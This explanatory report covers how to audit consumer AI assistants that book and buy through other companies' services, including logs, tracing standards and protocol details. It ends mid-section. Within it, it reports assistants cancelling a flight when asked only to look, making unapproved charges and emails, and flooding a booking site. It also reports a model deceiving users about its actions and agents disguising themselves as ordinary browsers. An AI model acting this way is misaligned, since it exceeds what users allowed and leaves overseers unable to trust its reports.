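# Accountability for consumer AI assistants that book, buy and order through other companies' services

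## How an assistant books or orders, and what has to be accounted for

A consumer AI assistant is an AI system that can use other companies' services for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. It can book a restaurant table, a hotel room or a flight, and it can order and pay for goods or a meal. By late 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Alibaba and a start-up called Instinct all offered assistants with some of these abilities.

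When the result is wrong, or the user never wanted it, accountability means being able to establish what the assistant did, whether the user had allowed it, and how it came to that result. This is difficult mainly because several companies share the job, although the user sees a single chat window. The assistant provider runs the assistant and holds the user's instructions. The services are the outside systems that the assistant contacts to search, book, order or pay, such as a delivery platform, an airline's website or a payment processor. The merchant sells the meal or the seat. *AI Concierge Services*, a note on travel bookings by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that one company may develop the assistant and another operate it.

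### One dinner order, step by step

In this invented example, a user asks an assistant at 17:40 for dinner for four, delivered by 19:00, under $80, with no peanuts. The assistant tries three services. Delivery service A offers three restaurants, the first marked sponsored. Service B doesn't answer within the time the assistant's software allows. The assistant reads restaurant site C but does nothing else there. It orders the sponsored option through A. The food costs $76, and fees bring the charge to $91. The order includes the peanut instruction as a free-text note. The meal arrives at 19:25.

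The assistant provider's model first turns the user's sentence into conditions it can check. A model is the trained network at the core of the assistant, which takes in text and produces text. The user's wording can be ambiguous. "Under $80" may cover the food alone or the whole charge, which matters in this order because the food costs $76 and the whole charge is $91. "No peanuts" may express a dislike or a dangerous allergy. The assistant can ask which the user means, or it can guess.

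The model cannot reach a network by itself, so to search, it writes a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. A tool call has the name of an operation (say, a restaurant search) and values for a set of fields, such as an address, a number of diners and a latest delivery time. The software sends the query to the service and returns the answer to the model as text. A condition with no field of its own has to be sent some other way or left out, which is how a peanut instruction ends up in a note that a cook may not read. The service controls what comes back. Company A picked the three restaurants and the sequence they appeared in, and the "sponsored" label normally means that a restaurant paid for its place.

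The model again compares the options and chooses one, using whatever text it has received, which includes nothing from B. It may weigh price against delivery time, or it may take the first result that looks acceptable, and it is hard to tell from the outside which it did.

Service A takes over at checkout. It fills the basket, adds $15 in fees and calculates the total, so the $91 figure may not exist until after the assistant has made its choice.

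Then a payment company moves the money, often with the user's approval. Stripe, whose Link wallet serves Muse, Instinct and xAI's Grok Bot, describes two ways of paying for Muse purchases. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse uses a payment method the user has saved. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases, the user approves the total in the chat. With Instinct, according to the newsletter Fintech Brainfood, Link sends a request showing the merchant and the amount, which the user approves in the Link app. Such a request would have shown the hungry user the $91 amount at least once, but it would not have mentioned 19:00 or peanuts.

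The restaurant and the courier fulfil the order. Service A sends the confirmation, either to the assistant or directly to the user's inbox. The confirmation usually repeats the order A received, which may differ from what the user asked for.

The assistant provider, service A and the payment company each keep a separate log, a record of events that a company's programs write to help with their operation and repair. Engineers design these logs for finding faults, so they omit much of the information needed to settle a dispute about a dinner.

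### Four routes to a service

How an assistant reaches a service affects what it can do there and who has a record of it afterwards.

A direct programming connection is a set of operations that a service opens to the assistant's software, with fixed input fields and response formats. The restaurant-booking platform Resy has such connections with two assistants. According to Resy, diners using ChatGPT choose a time, enter their details and confirm the reservation inside the conversation, while users of Anthropic's assistant Claude can browse available tables in real time after connecting the Resy app. Resy and the assistant's developer have agreed to the arrangement in each case, and one tool call can correspond to one recognisable act, such as reserving a table for four at 19:30.

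Companies have to build those connections pair by pair. A shared commerce protocol is meant to avoid this by providing a published format for product listings, baskets and payment messages, so that any assistant that follows the format can buy from any merchant that does. OpenAI and Stripe published one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025, and Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. A related draft standard, WebMCP, applies to individual websites. Fintech Brainfood explains that it lets a business offer assistants a reliable "change booking" action, so the model no longer has to guess which button changes a booking.

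The assistant can also operate a website or an app much as the user would, signed in with the user's login. Its software opens the page in a browser, sends the model the screen's contents, and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model outputs. This needs no agreement with the service, so it works for businesses that will never build a connection. Fintech Brainfood describes using Instinct to book a family Sunday lunch through a local pub's "slightly idiosyncratic" web form, and later to move the booking twice.

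Booking through a website's pages also fails easily. The consultancy Bain tested this in *Is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings* and found that two-factor checks, session time-outs and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep software out) frequently stopped an assistant partway through. Some companies forbid the practice. United Airlines has banned assistants from booking for its customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026). This route also makes accountability harder, because a tool call may amount to "click here", and nobody can tell what the click did without knowing what the page showed at that moment.

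Last, the assistant can telephone. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a very realistic voice. He thought something was slightly off and asked whether it was a bot. It answered, "Yes this is an AI booking process." A booking made this way leaves an entry in the restaurant's diary and any recording or transcript the assistant provider keeps. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurant operators were having trouble with automated reservation requests that November, the month Meta brought Muse to the UK.

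### What the products do

Muse had launched in the United States two months earlier. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant with a dedicated cloud computer and its own browser. Muse can fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, but it checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase. It can use passwords in its secure storage without seeing them. A separate AI system, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Meta also promises users a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do. Because this is Meta's own launch description, it is better evidence of what the company intends than of how the trail would hold up in a dispute. Even a perfect record of Muse's actions couldn't show why a delivery service ranked one restaurant first.

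Instinct has no app, so users text, call or email it. 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, describes an assistant with its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer. It uses the computer to operate websites, read verification codes and pay with the user's bank card. By the end of September 2026, its transactions were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of that in travel, and new users still needed an invitation.

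Shinn's plan for making money affects how far users can trust Instinct's choices. Shinn argues that an assistant funded by advertising will manipulate its users, and so plans to keep the service free for consumers and charge businesses a commission on each transaction. Commissions are probably better than advertising, but they don't remove the problem, because the provider earns more when the assistant favors a merchant that pays a higher commission.

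Much of what ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can do relies on direct connections to other companies' services. Komando (2026), in *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, describes ChatGPT finding open tables, booking them and joining a waitlist on the review site Yelp, all in the chat. On 12 August 2026 Google expanded the set of apps that Gemini can connect to, and Sacra's *Merchant-Neutral Action Network* lists Ticketmaster, OpenTable and the medical-appointment service Zocdoc among them. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant, with connections to services such as OpenTable. Amazon said that Alexa+ would also navigate websites by itself, for instance to arrange an oven repair.

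When Alexa+ orders from Amazon's own shop, one company runs both the assistant and the store. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, went further in January 2026, when it linked its Qwen app to its shopping platform Taobao, which also delivers meals, to its travel site Fliggy, and to Alipay, the payment system of its affiliate Ant Group. If the dinner order had gone through an arrangement like this, one group of companies would hold the user's words, the list of restaurants, the sale of the sponsored place, the payment and the courier's timestamps. That group could reconstruct the evening far more easily, because it would not have to ask a rival for records. Anyone else would find its account harder to check, because only the restaurant, and the user's bank if the payment drew on a bank card, would have independent records. The group would also have sold the sponsored place that its own assistant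 acted on.

### What Instinct's users reported

The best-known complaints of 2026 concern Instinct. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) gives second-hand accounts of three, all user reports, with links to The Atlantic, Business Insider and users' posts on X.

One user said they asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight before showing what this would cost. A man in Los Angeles reported a $200 charge for a restaurant reservation that he had not authorised (the article calls it a no-show fee in the headline and a cancellation fee in the text). A third user temporarily lost access to his Resy account after Instinct bombarded the platform with reservation attempts. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, describes what is probably the same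 case, but as a ban. According to Jackson, Resy acted in August against an entrepreneur whose assistant had looked for a table at one Manhattan restaurant "hundreds of times every hour of the day".

The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports two more cases. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said Instinct had sent an innocuous email without checking first. Another tester, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and still received a summary of her inbox hours later.

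Five anecdotes can't show how often Instinct goes wrong, and neither can one delighted user's account in Fintech Brainfood. The anecdotes are useful because they show what each user would have needed to know next.

### Contacts, authorisation and reasons

Vo's case depends on which services the assistant contacted. Either Instinct was still fetching mail from Google after she had withdrawn its access, or it was reading copies it had already stored. When she asked, it told her that it kept the emails for later searches. The AI Downside rightly says that the summary does not prove any new fetching, since it would look the same either way. A list of contacts with times would settle the question. In the dinner order, the user has a confirmation from A and may not know that B and C were involved. "Contacted" also covers different actions here, because the assistant placed an order with A, read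 C without asking it for anything, and sent B a request that B may not have received.

What the user authorised is a separate matter. The flight report is almost entirely about this. Nobody disputes that Instinct was supposed to deal with that booking, but the complaint is that it had permission only to look, not to cancel. With the $200 reservation, the user denies having given any permission. The dinner is less clear, as real instructions tend to be. If the user approved a total of $91 on a payment screen, that largely answers a complaint about the price. If the assistant was buying under a standing permission, the answer depends on what "under $80" meant. The deadline is a different kind of condition, because when the order was placed nobody could know that the food would come at 19:25. It therefore matters what delivery time A had quoted.

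An account also has to explain why the assistant settled on this outcome. An assistant can follow its instructions and still choose badly, or choose in someone else's interest. It may have picked the sponsored restaurant because the other two couldn't deliver in time, or because the sponsored one came first in the list. B's silence may have removed a better option. Similarly, the flight may have been cancelled because the model misread the request, or because the page showed the terms only after a button that also cancelled the ticket. The user loses the seat either way, but the two causes need different fixes, perhaps from different companies.

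Who bears the loss when a booking fails depends on contracts and law as well as on what happened. Morgan Lewis describes how the argument tends to go: the hotel blames outdated information on the booking platform, the platform blames the AI vendor, and the vendor blames an ambiguous instruction. Good records can test these claims. But even if the assistant misread the request, its provider may refuse to reimburse a traveller who approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. Sometimes a loss is reimbursed without any inquiry into the assistant's conduct. Eligible Muse purchases through Link carry free cover for lost or damaged items, and a claim for a lost parcel need not address why Muse chose that shop.

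## What ordinary application logs show and what they miss

When a complaint about an assistant leads to an inquiry, the inquiry starts with existing records. Companies have the records they keep for their own purposes, such as sending out orders and settling payments. The user has a chat, an inbox and perhaps a browser history. These records are enough for many complaints, but they work badly when the parties agree that an order exists but disagree about whether the user wanted it.

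### Seven records that exist by default

Fields differ from company to company, so the table gives typical ones.

| Record | Who holds it | Typical fields | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Assistant provider; the user can read it | User's messages, assistant's replies, approval requests and answers, times | Authorisation; also the assistant's own account of its contacts and reasons |
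| Tool-call log | Assistant provider | Operation, values sent, reply or error, start time, duration | Contacts the assistant's software made directly |
| Web server log | Each service | Caller's internet address, time, page requested, status code, browser name the caller gave | Contacts, from the service's side |
| Order database | Service or merchant that took the order | Order number, account, items, price, notes, changes of status | The action taken, but not whether the user allowed it |
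| Payment authorisation | Payment company and the user's bank | Amount, currency, merchant name, time, approval or refusal code | The charge, and sometimes the user's approval of an amount |
| Browser or device history | The user, or the assistant provider if the browser runs in the cloud | Page addresses, page titles, times of visits | Contacts made through a browser |
| Confirmation email | The user and the sender | Order number, items, total, date, cancellation terms | The terms the merchant accepted |

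The chat history is the only one of the seven that bears on contacts, authorisation and reasons. The user's messages are good evidence of what the user asked for. The assistant's messages are weaker evidence, because they are a model's description of its own work and can be false. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which draws on the newsletter Platformer, reports that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. If a chat contains the line "I checked three restaurants", an investigator still has to look in the tool-call log to confirm it.

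A web server log is more dependable but covers a narrower range of facts. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* gives a typical list of what a company collects when someone uses its site: the internet address, the browser type and settings, and the date and time of the request. Servers usually also record the page requested and a numeric status code, such as 200 for success. They normally leave out what the visitor typed into a form. In the dinner example, service A's web log could show, to the second, when somebody submitted the checkout form, but the peanut note would be only in the order database.

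The payment authorisation usually doesn't list the items bought, so the bank can confirm that A charged $91 but not whether the charge was for dinner for four or a case of wine.

A browser history shows an assistant's visits only if the assistant used that browser, and ChatGPT can use several. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer, with its own signed-in sessions and cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning browser). Those visits don't appear in the history on the user's own laptop. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the desktop app has its own separate browser, and an extension lets ChatGPT work inside the user's existing Chrome profile. Visits made through the extension are presumably recorded in the same history as the user's own, with nothing to distinguish them.

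### Disputes that these records settle

Suppose the card statement shows two charges of $91 for the dinner. If A's order database contains only one order, A or the payment company has charged twice and owes a refund, and nobody needs to examine the assistant. If it contains two orders, forty seconds apart, the tool-call log shows whether the assistant sent the order twice, as software sometimes does when a reply is slow. If the assistant sent it only once, the fault is probably A's. An ordinary support desk can work this out from a few log lines.

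Sometimes the user causes a duplicate order. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that the final screenshot could appear blank even when the task was complete, and told users to check the result before trying again. A user who skipped that check could order twice, and the chat history would show both requests.

A wrong date is just as easy to spot when the chat shows Saturday and the confirmation shows Friday. Web server logs also show request volume. Resy complained that an assistant searched for one restaurant's tables hundreds of times an hour, which a service can establish by counting log entries.

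These records cost almost nothing extra, because the companies would keep them anyway. They also come from companies with different interests. The bank has no particular reason to support A's account, and A has no reason to support the assistant provider's. When their records agree, they are good evidence of what happened, arguably better than a very detailed trail that one company keeps about its own product. Ordinary logs also contain less information about the user than a full recording of every task would.

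The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that logs of an assistant's actions could also help a company show that the user had authorised a purchase. The think tank has in mind logs that capture the "what, when, and why" of a decision, whereas most default logs record what happened and when, but not why.

### A shirt to find but not to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a hypothetical purchase in which every company's record is accurate but a dispute over it still can't be settled. Aashis Luitel teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands.

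A user tells an assistant to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The assistant finds one and orders it anyway, and the user challenges the charge. The merchant's record shows that the order came through the user's account. The assistant provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. Nothing in the three records links the charge to the task the user gave the assistant.

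The merchant accepted the order because of a permission that may have been weeks old. Many websites let a user connect an outside program through OAuth, a standard protocol that gives the program an access token, a piece of data that lets it use the account without the password. In Luitel's case the token allows checkout, regardless of what the user typed today. Because the token still works, the merchant's system completes the sale. The merchant never receives the instruction "do not buy", which stays with the assistant provider.

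The provider's record is not enough by itself to show that the assistant disobeyed the user, even though it contains a ban on buying and the user has received a shirt. The same three records would exist if the user had changed their mind and bought the shirt by hand an hour later, or if the assistant had bought it under another instruction, such as a forgotten request to replace worn-out work clothes. A tool-call log showing a checkout request to that merchant during the shirt task would largely settle which of these happened. But the user would depend on the provider to have logged the call and to hand over evidence against itself.

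Matching the records is also difficult. The merchant may recognise the assistant provider without being able to identify the particular assistant, and the payment service may label the same customer differently. In Luitel's doctoral research, which followed organisations through years of data-breach records, one organisation's history split into several incomplete ones whenever an identifier changed or failed to match. Luitel proposes a shared reference for each task, which would solve the matching problem and lead investigators to the transaction, but they would still need evidence that the user had allowed it.

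The complaint that Instinct cancelled a flight when its user had only asked about the terms is similar. The airline would have seen a valid cancellation from the customer's account, but it had no access to the chat that limited what Instinct could do. Luitel concedes that a $30 shirt is easy to dismiss, but the records can fail in the same way when an assistant moves $40,000 or requests a prescription refill.

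### Contacts that leave no entry

Luitel's companies at least have a record of everything they did. Real logs have holes, and several of them hide contacts altogether.

One reason logs miss actions is that a tool call often starts another program, and the log may cover only the call. An entry such as "browser task, 48 seconds, succeeded" can cover visits to a dozen pages, which nobody can list unless the browser program keeps its own log. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since retired, describes such a gap in the logs OpenAI offered to business customers. Those logs showed conversations that involved the agent but left out its individual actions, including its requests to apps and its use of the virtual computer. An auditor could have seen that someone asked for a hotel, but not which sites the agent opened.

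The assistant's log also records only the companies the assistant contacts directly. A travel site may get its rooms from a wholesaler, which won't appear in the log. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a retail example, Amazon's "Buy For Me", which sends a customer's payment details and shipping address to an outside merchant while the customer stays on Amazon's website. If an assistant shopped through such a feature, its log would show Amazon but not the merchant that received the user's address. The merchant would appear only in Amazon's records and its own.

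When an assistant works in a browser where the user has already signed in, the session can look like the user's own, because the service's log shows the user's account and often the user's browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 AI agents and found that six explicitly presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from residential or local internet addresses. As a result, an honest user can't prove that the assistant placed an order, and an honest merchant can't refute a customer who regrets a purchase and blames the assistant.

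Application logs can easily miss failed and repeated requests. The software that sends a request may retry it twice without reporting the retries to the program that called it, so three attempts appear as one log entry. The receiving web server generally writes its log entry when it finishes responding. A request that crashed the server's program halfway, or never arrived, may leave no entry there.

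Busy systems also produce more records than their owners want to pay to store, so many companies keep only a random sample. For example, the web page on which Meta published Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) uses a monitoring tool, Sentry, that is set to keep detailed records of a random 5% of visits. This setting applies to Meta's website, not to Muse's own records, and it is sensible for measuring how fast pages load. But if a delivery service sampled its searches at that rate, it would have no record of a particular customer's search 19 times out of 20.

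### What the assistant had in front of it

Even a complete list of the sites an assistant contacted can leave out what it read there, because logs usually keep a page's address but not its contents. Opening the same address later may not show what the assistant saw. Restaurant site C may have a different menu the next morning, and the price of a flight can change within minutes.

Screenshots help where they exist. The retired ChatGPT agent took them as it worked and kept them with the conversation. It took none while the user was controlling the browser, which protected passwords but also meant that if the user took over at checkout, the screenshots stopped just before the most disputed step.

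Logs often omit the options the assistant rejected. A delivery service's order database records only the orders placed, and the service often has no further use for a list of restaurants after sending it in response to a search. Storing every list would also take far more space than storing the orders. The assistant provider may have a copy if its tool-call log keeps full replies, but engineers often shorten long replies or keep only the status and duration. Without the list, nobody can judge the assistant's choice. A $76 dinner looks poor if a $50 one would have come sooner, but quite reasonable if the other options were two restaurants that couldn't deliver until 20:00.

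Companies also remove fields on purpose. Many employees can read a log, and logs leak, so engineers mask card numbers, passwords and addresses. OpenAI states that a username and password entered in the cloud browser's secure form go directly to the remote browser, that the model can't see them, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. But a broad filter may also blank out free-text notes, because customers put medical details in them. The log would then show that the dinner order had a note, but not that the note mentioned peanuts.

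### Clocks and deletion

Each company timestamps its records with its own clock, and small differences between clocks can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose A's log shows a fee increase at 17:44:05, and the payment company's log shows the user's approval at 17:44:08. Going by these times, the user approved the higher price. But if A's clock was running five seconds slow, the fee actually rose at 17:44:10, after the approval. Well-run servers correct their clocks over the network and rarely drift that far. Time zone mistakes are more common and shift timestamps by whole hours. The apparent order can also depend on whether a program records when a request starts or when it ends.

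Deletion is a bigger problem, particularly in travel. Someone who books in January for August may not discover until they arrive that the room type is wrong. The companies will still have the order and payment records, which they need for their accounts, but they may have deleted the web server logs after a few weeks and may never have saved the search results.

Records can also be lost when a company retires a product. OpenAI has retired Atlas, its web browser with ChatGPT built in, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* says that browsing history does not transfer automatically. A user who let Atlas make bookings may have lost the list of pages it opened.

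### Events without reasons

Even with perfect clocks and unlimited storage, an ordinary application log would only list events. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, separates what influenced a decision from what justified it. A reply to a tool call can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in the assistant's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

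In the dinner example, the log might show that A's list of restaurants arrived at 17:41 and that the order went out at 17:42. The list surely influenced the order, but the price, the delivery time, the "sponsored" label and the restaurant's position at the top all arrived in that one reply, so the log can't show how much each one mattered. It also can't show whether the model would have chosen differently if B had answered.

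Wang and colleagues also found that few of the systems they surveyed were reported to keep tamper-evident records, which reveal any later change. The owner of an ordinary log can edit it, which matters more when the owner is a party to the dispute than when engineers are using the log for debugging.

### The dinner from default logs alone

If every company cooperated, the default logs would establish much of what happened with the dinner order. The chat log contains the user's exact request, sent at 17:40. The provider's tool-call log should show a search at A, a call to B that timed out, a page read at C and an order placed with A. A's order database lists $76 for food, $15 in fees, the peanut note and the courier's arrival at 19:25. The payment company has a record of the $91 payment and of the user's approval, if it asked for one.

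That is probably enough to explain the late delivery, provided A stored the delivery time it quoted. If A quoted 18:50, the restaurant or the courier was late. If A quoted 19:20, the assistant ordered a meal that was due after the deadline.

An empty log at B would not show whether B received the search and was slow to respond or never received it. C's log would have a page view that looks like any other visitor's, and nobody could tell what was on the menu at that moment. The prices and delivery times of the two rejected restaurants survive only if the provider kept A's full reply. No log would show what the user meant by "under $80", because the user never explained it. A quite likely has a record of the sponsored placement, since it has to bill the restaurant, but that record would be in A's advertising accounts, where diners won't see it. It would show that the restaurant paid, but not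 that the payment influenced the model's choice.

A user acting alone has much less evidence: the chat, the confirmation and a line on a bank statement. These show the price, and the user can see the delay by checking the time.

### What users can see and export

In the AI Agent Index, the widest comparison of products, Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

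These figures are already somewhat old. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they describe products as of 31 December 2025 and are based on public information, with no experimental testing. OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent and Atlas, and Meta's Muse did not exist at that date. Thirteen of the 30 products were built for businesses.

In ChatGPT, as OpenAI's help pages described it in early December 2026, the conversation is the user's main record. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it opens a new website in the cloud browser, and OpenAI says it also asks in the chat before confirming a booking or making a payment. The default setting therefore leaves the user with a rough list of websites, while users who switch to automatic approval will see far fewer of these requests. Even by default the list is incomplete, because ChatGPT may choose to use a connected app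 instead of the browser.

The "Active sessions" page in ChatGPT's settings doesn't show everything ChatGPT has access to. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* explains that the page leaves out connected apps and third-party app sessions.

Users can also download their data. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a compressed file containing the user's conversations, in a machine-readable format, and "other relevant account data". The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours for exports requested from the settings menu. The description doesn't mention a tool-call log or a list of services contacted, so in a dispute the export is good evidence of what the user typed but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT did.

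Users can also destroy this evidence by deleting their chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats stay until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, and nobody can restore them to the account. It may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days. The retired ChatGPT agent kept its browsing history and screenshots with the conversation until the user deleted them. OpenAI's page on the cloud browser describes no browsing history of this kind and refers users to their general data settings for the handling of information from websites.

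A chat is a weaker record of authorisation when the assistant starts the task itself. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced the launch of one such product on 29 September 2026 and included a section on reviewing and approving actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* extended it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user gave no original instruction to compare the result with, only an approval, so a dispute would depend on exactly what the approval message said.

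Meta makes the strongest promise, a complete audit trail for Muse, but The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) doesn't report how long the trail is kept or whether a user can export it. SiliconANGLE reports that everything leaving the user's cloud machine has to pass the Sentinel, which makes the Sentinel a good place to record contacts with outside services. It should also record contacts made by helper programs, as long as they run inside the machine.

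According to The Next Web, Meta also plans a confidential version of Muse, due later in 2026, in which Meta can't observe what happens inside the workspace. This would improve privacy, but Meta might have little evidence to produce in a dispute, and a user who wanted to prove what Muse had done would need to have kept their own records.

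## Recording every service the assistant contacts

An assistant provider can fill many of the gaps in default logs by recording every contact as it happens, under one identifier for the task. Engineers have long used this method, called distributed tracing, to find faults in websites whose pages depend on dozens of separate programs. It works best when one company runs all the programs, but one company rarely runs all the programs involved when an assistant orders dinner.

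### How a trace grows

When the request for dinner arrives at 17:40, the provider's software generates a trace identifier, a long random number that will appear in every record of this task. It also opens a span for the whole task. A span is a record of one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and an identifier. Each later operation, such as the search at A, gets its own span, which also stores the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The spans form a tree with the user's request at the root.

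Before sending the search to A, the software writes the trace identifier and the search span's identifier into the headers, the lines of technical information at the top of a web request. If A's server supports tracing, it opens a span with the search span as its parent. It then sends an updated header to any program it calls, such as the one that ranks restaurants. The trace identifier stays the same across all these services, while the parent identifier changes at every step, according to the web reference http.dev.

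Investigators can use the tree to detect clocks that disagree, which ordinary logs don't let them do. A can't have started answering a search before the assistant sent it, so if A's span begins three seconds before its parent, the two clocks disagree by at least three seconds. Tracing software can also give every retry its own span, so that three attempts to reach B no longer look like one.

### The header that goes with each request

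W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, fixes the header's format so that companies with different tracing software can read each other's. For the search at A, the header might be:

```
traceparent: 00-4f0c8a2e91b7d3564ae01f7b2c9d8e63-82c4f0197be6a35d-01
```

It has four fields, all in hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

| Field | Length | Value here | Meaning |
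|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 digits | 00 | The version of the format |
| trace-id | 32 digits | 4f0c…8e63 | The whole task |
| parent-id | 16 digits | 82c4…a35d | The sender's current operation |
| trace-flags | 2 digits | 01 | The sender may have recorded this operation |

A second header, tracestate, holds up to 32 entries in which tracing products store their own data. W3C forbids personal or sensitive information in either header, so neither is suitable for an instruction such as "do not buy". A companion draft, Baggage, lets an application attach its own labels.

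The flag in the last field is only a recommendation, and A may still record nothing. W3C warns that traces become fragmented when each company decides separately what to keep. If the assistant provider keeps everything and two services each keep a random 5% of their traffic, both services will have kept their part of only one task in 400, on average.

A company can instead wait for the result before deciding which tasks to keep, and keep every task that ended in an order or an error. That would lose tasks in which the assistant only read something, like the email fetching that Claire Vo suspected. Companies can also choose tasks by trace identifier. Because the identifiers are random, companies that all keep the same 5% range will keep the same tasks. A later W3C draft adds a flag that marks an identifier as random, so that receivers can tell when this method is safe to use.

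### What a span contains

W3C's header says nothing about what a company should write in its spans. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tracing software, publishes naming rules for this. Under its rules for AI systems, a span named `invoke_agent` covers a run of the assistant and a span named `execute_tool` covers each tool call. A record of the moment the assistant ordered dinner could look like this:

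```
trace id                    4f0c8a2e91b7d3564ae01f7b2c9d8e63
span id                     b7e3105fd82c496a
parent span id              1d5e7a90c3f24b68
span name                   execute_tool place_order
start / end                 17:42:03.118 / 17:42:05.340
gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name            place_order
gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_07
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  {"restaurant": "r-318", "people": 4,
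                             "note": "no peanuts"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result     {"order": "A-5521", "food": 76, "fees": 15}
```

The last two lines are the most useful in a dispute, but most providers' traces may well lack them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the arguments and the result optional, and advises tracing software not to capture the user's messages or the model's output unless the developer turns this on. This protects privacy and saves space, but a trace with the default settings would show only that the assistant placed an order at 17:42 and that the call took 2.2 seconds. It would omit the peanut note.

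For live products with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. This is probably the best option for disputes, because support staff could read the tree of spans without seeing anyone's address or allergies, and the provider could open the content only for an inquiry.

The rules also define no field for the outside company's address in the `execute_tool` span. The `invoke_agent` span has a `server.address` field, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines it as the address of the AI system's own server. A provider could therefore follow the AI rules fully and still produce a tree of spans that doesn't identify the delivery service, unless the tool's name does. A contact record needs both the `execute_tool` span and the span beneath it, which follows OpenTelemetry's older rules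 for ordinary web requests and contains the address.

Other fields record the assistant's name and version, the model and the conversation. In a commentary on the rules, TinyFish points out that these fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

OpenTelemetry's AI rules are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that every release from v1.37 to v1.41 changed the AI fields, and that v1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved the AI rules to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Because of these changes, an investigator comparing two companies' traces may find the same fact under two names.

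### Trace data in the Model Context Protocol

Direct connections between assistants and services often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open format for tool calls that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In its version of 28 July 2026, trace data goes in `_meta`, a section of each message for technical data. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` there and requires W3C's formats for their values. The values are optional, so an order without them is still valid, but the service then has nothing that links the order to the assistant's trace.

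Some developers were already sending trace data this way. According to the proposal that Model Context Protocol adopted, the names had to be the same everywhere because if one developer added a prefix to `traceparent`, another's software would not recognise it and the trace would break.

Support varies between the software packages that developers use. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby package delivers trace data unchanged but leaves developers to connect it to a tracing program. The 2.x versions of the Python package pass trace data on automatically, according to the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents.

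The July version also removed the session identifier, which a service issued on first contact and every later request had to include. Each request is now self-contained. A service that has to remember a basket between calls can issue a basket number, which the model sends back with the next call. If the assistant sends neither trace data nor such a number, A cannot tell from the protocol that the search and the order belonged to one task. The user's login may connect them, but it would connect them equally well to an unrelated order from the week before.

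According to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), web requests must now also name the operation in two headers, so anyone recording traffic in transit can use network equipment to distinguish a search from an order without opening the message. Servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match, which makes the headers fairly good evidence of what the assistant asked for. The names of the two programs are much weaker evidence, because each program reports its own name and the protocol doesn't verify it.

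### Inside the software, at a gateway, or in the operating system

A provider can see which services the assistant contacts by monitoring the assistant's software, a gateway that all outgoing traffic must pass through, or the operating system of the computer the assistant runs on.

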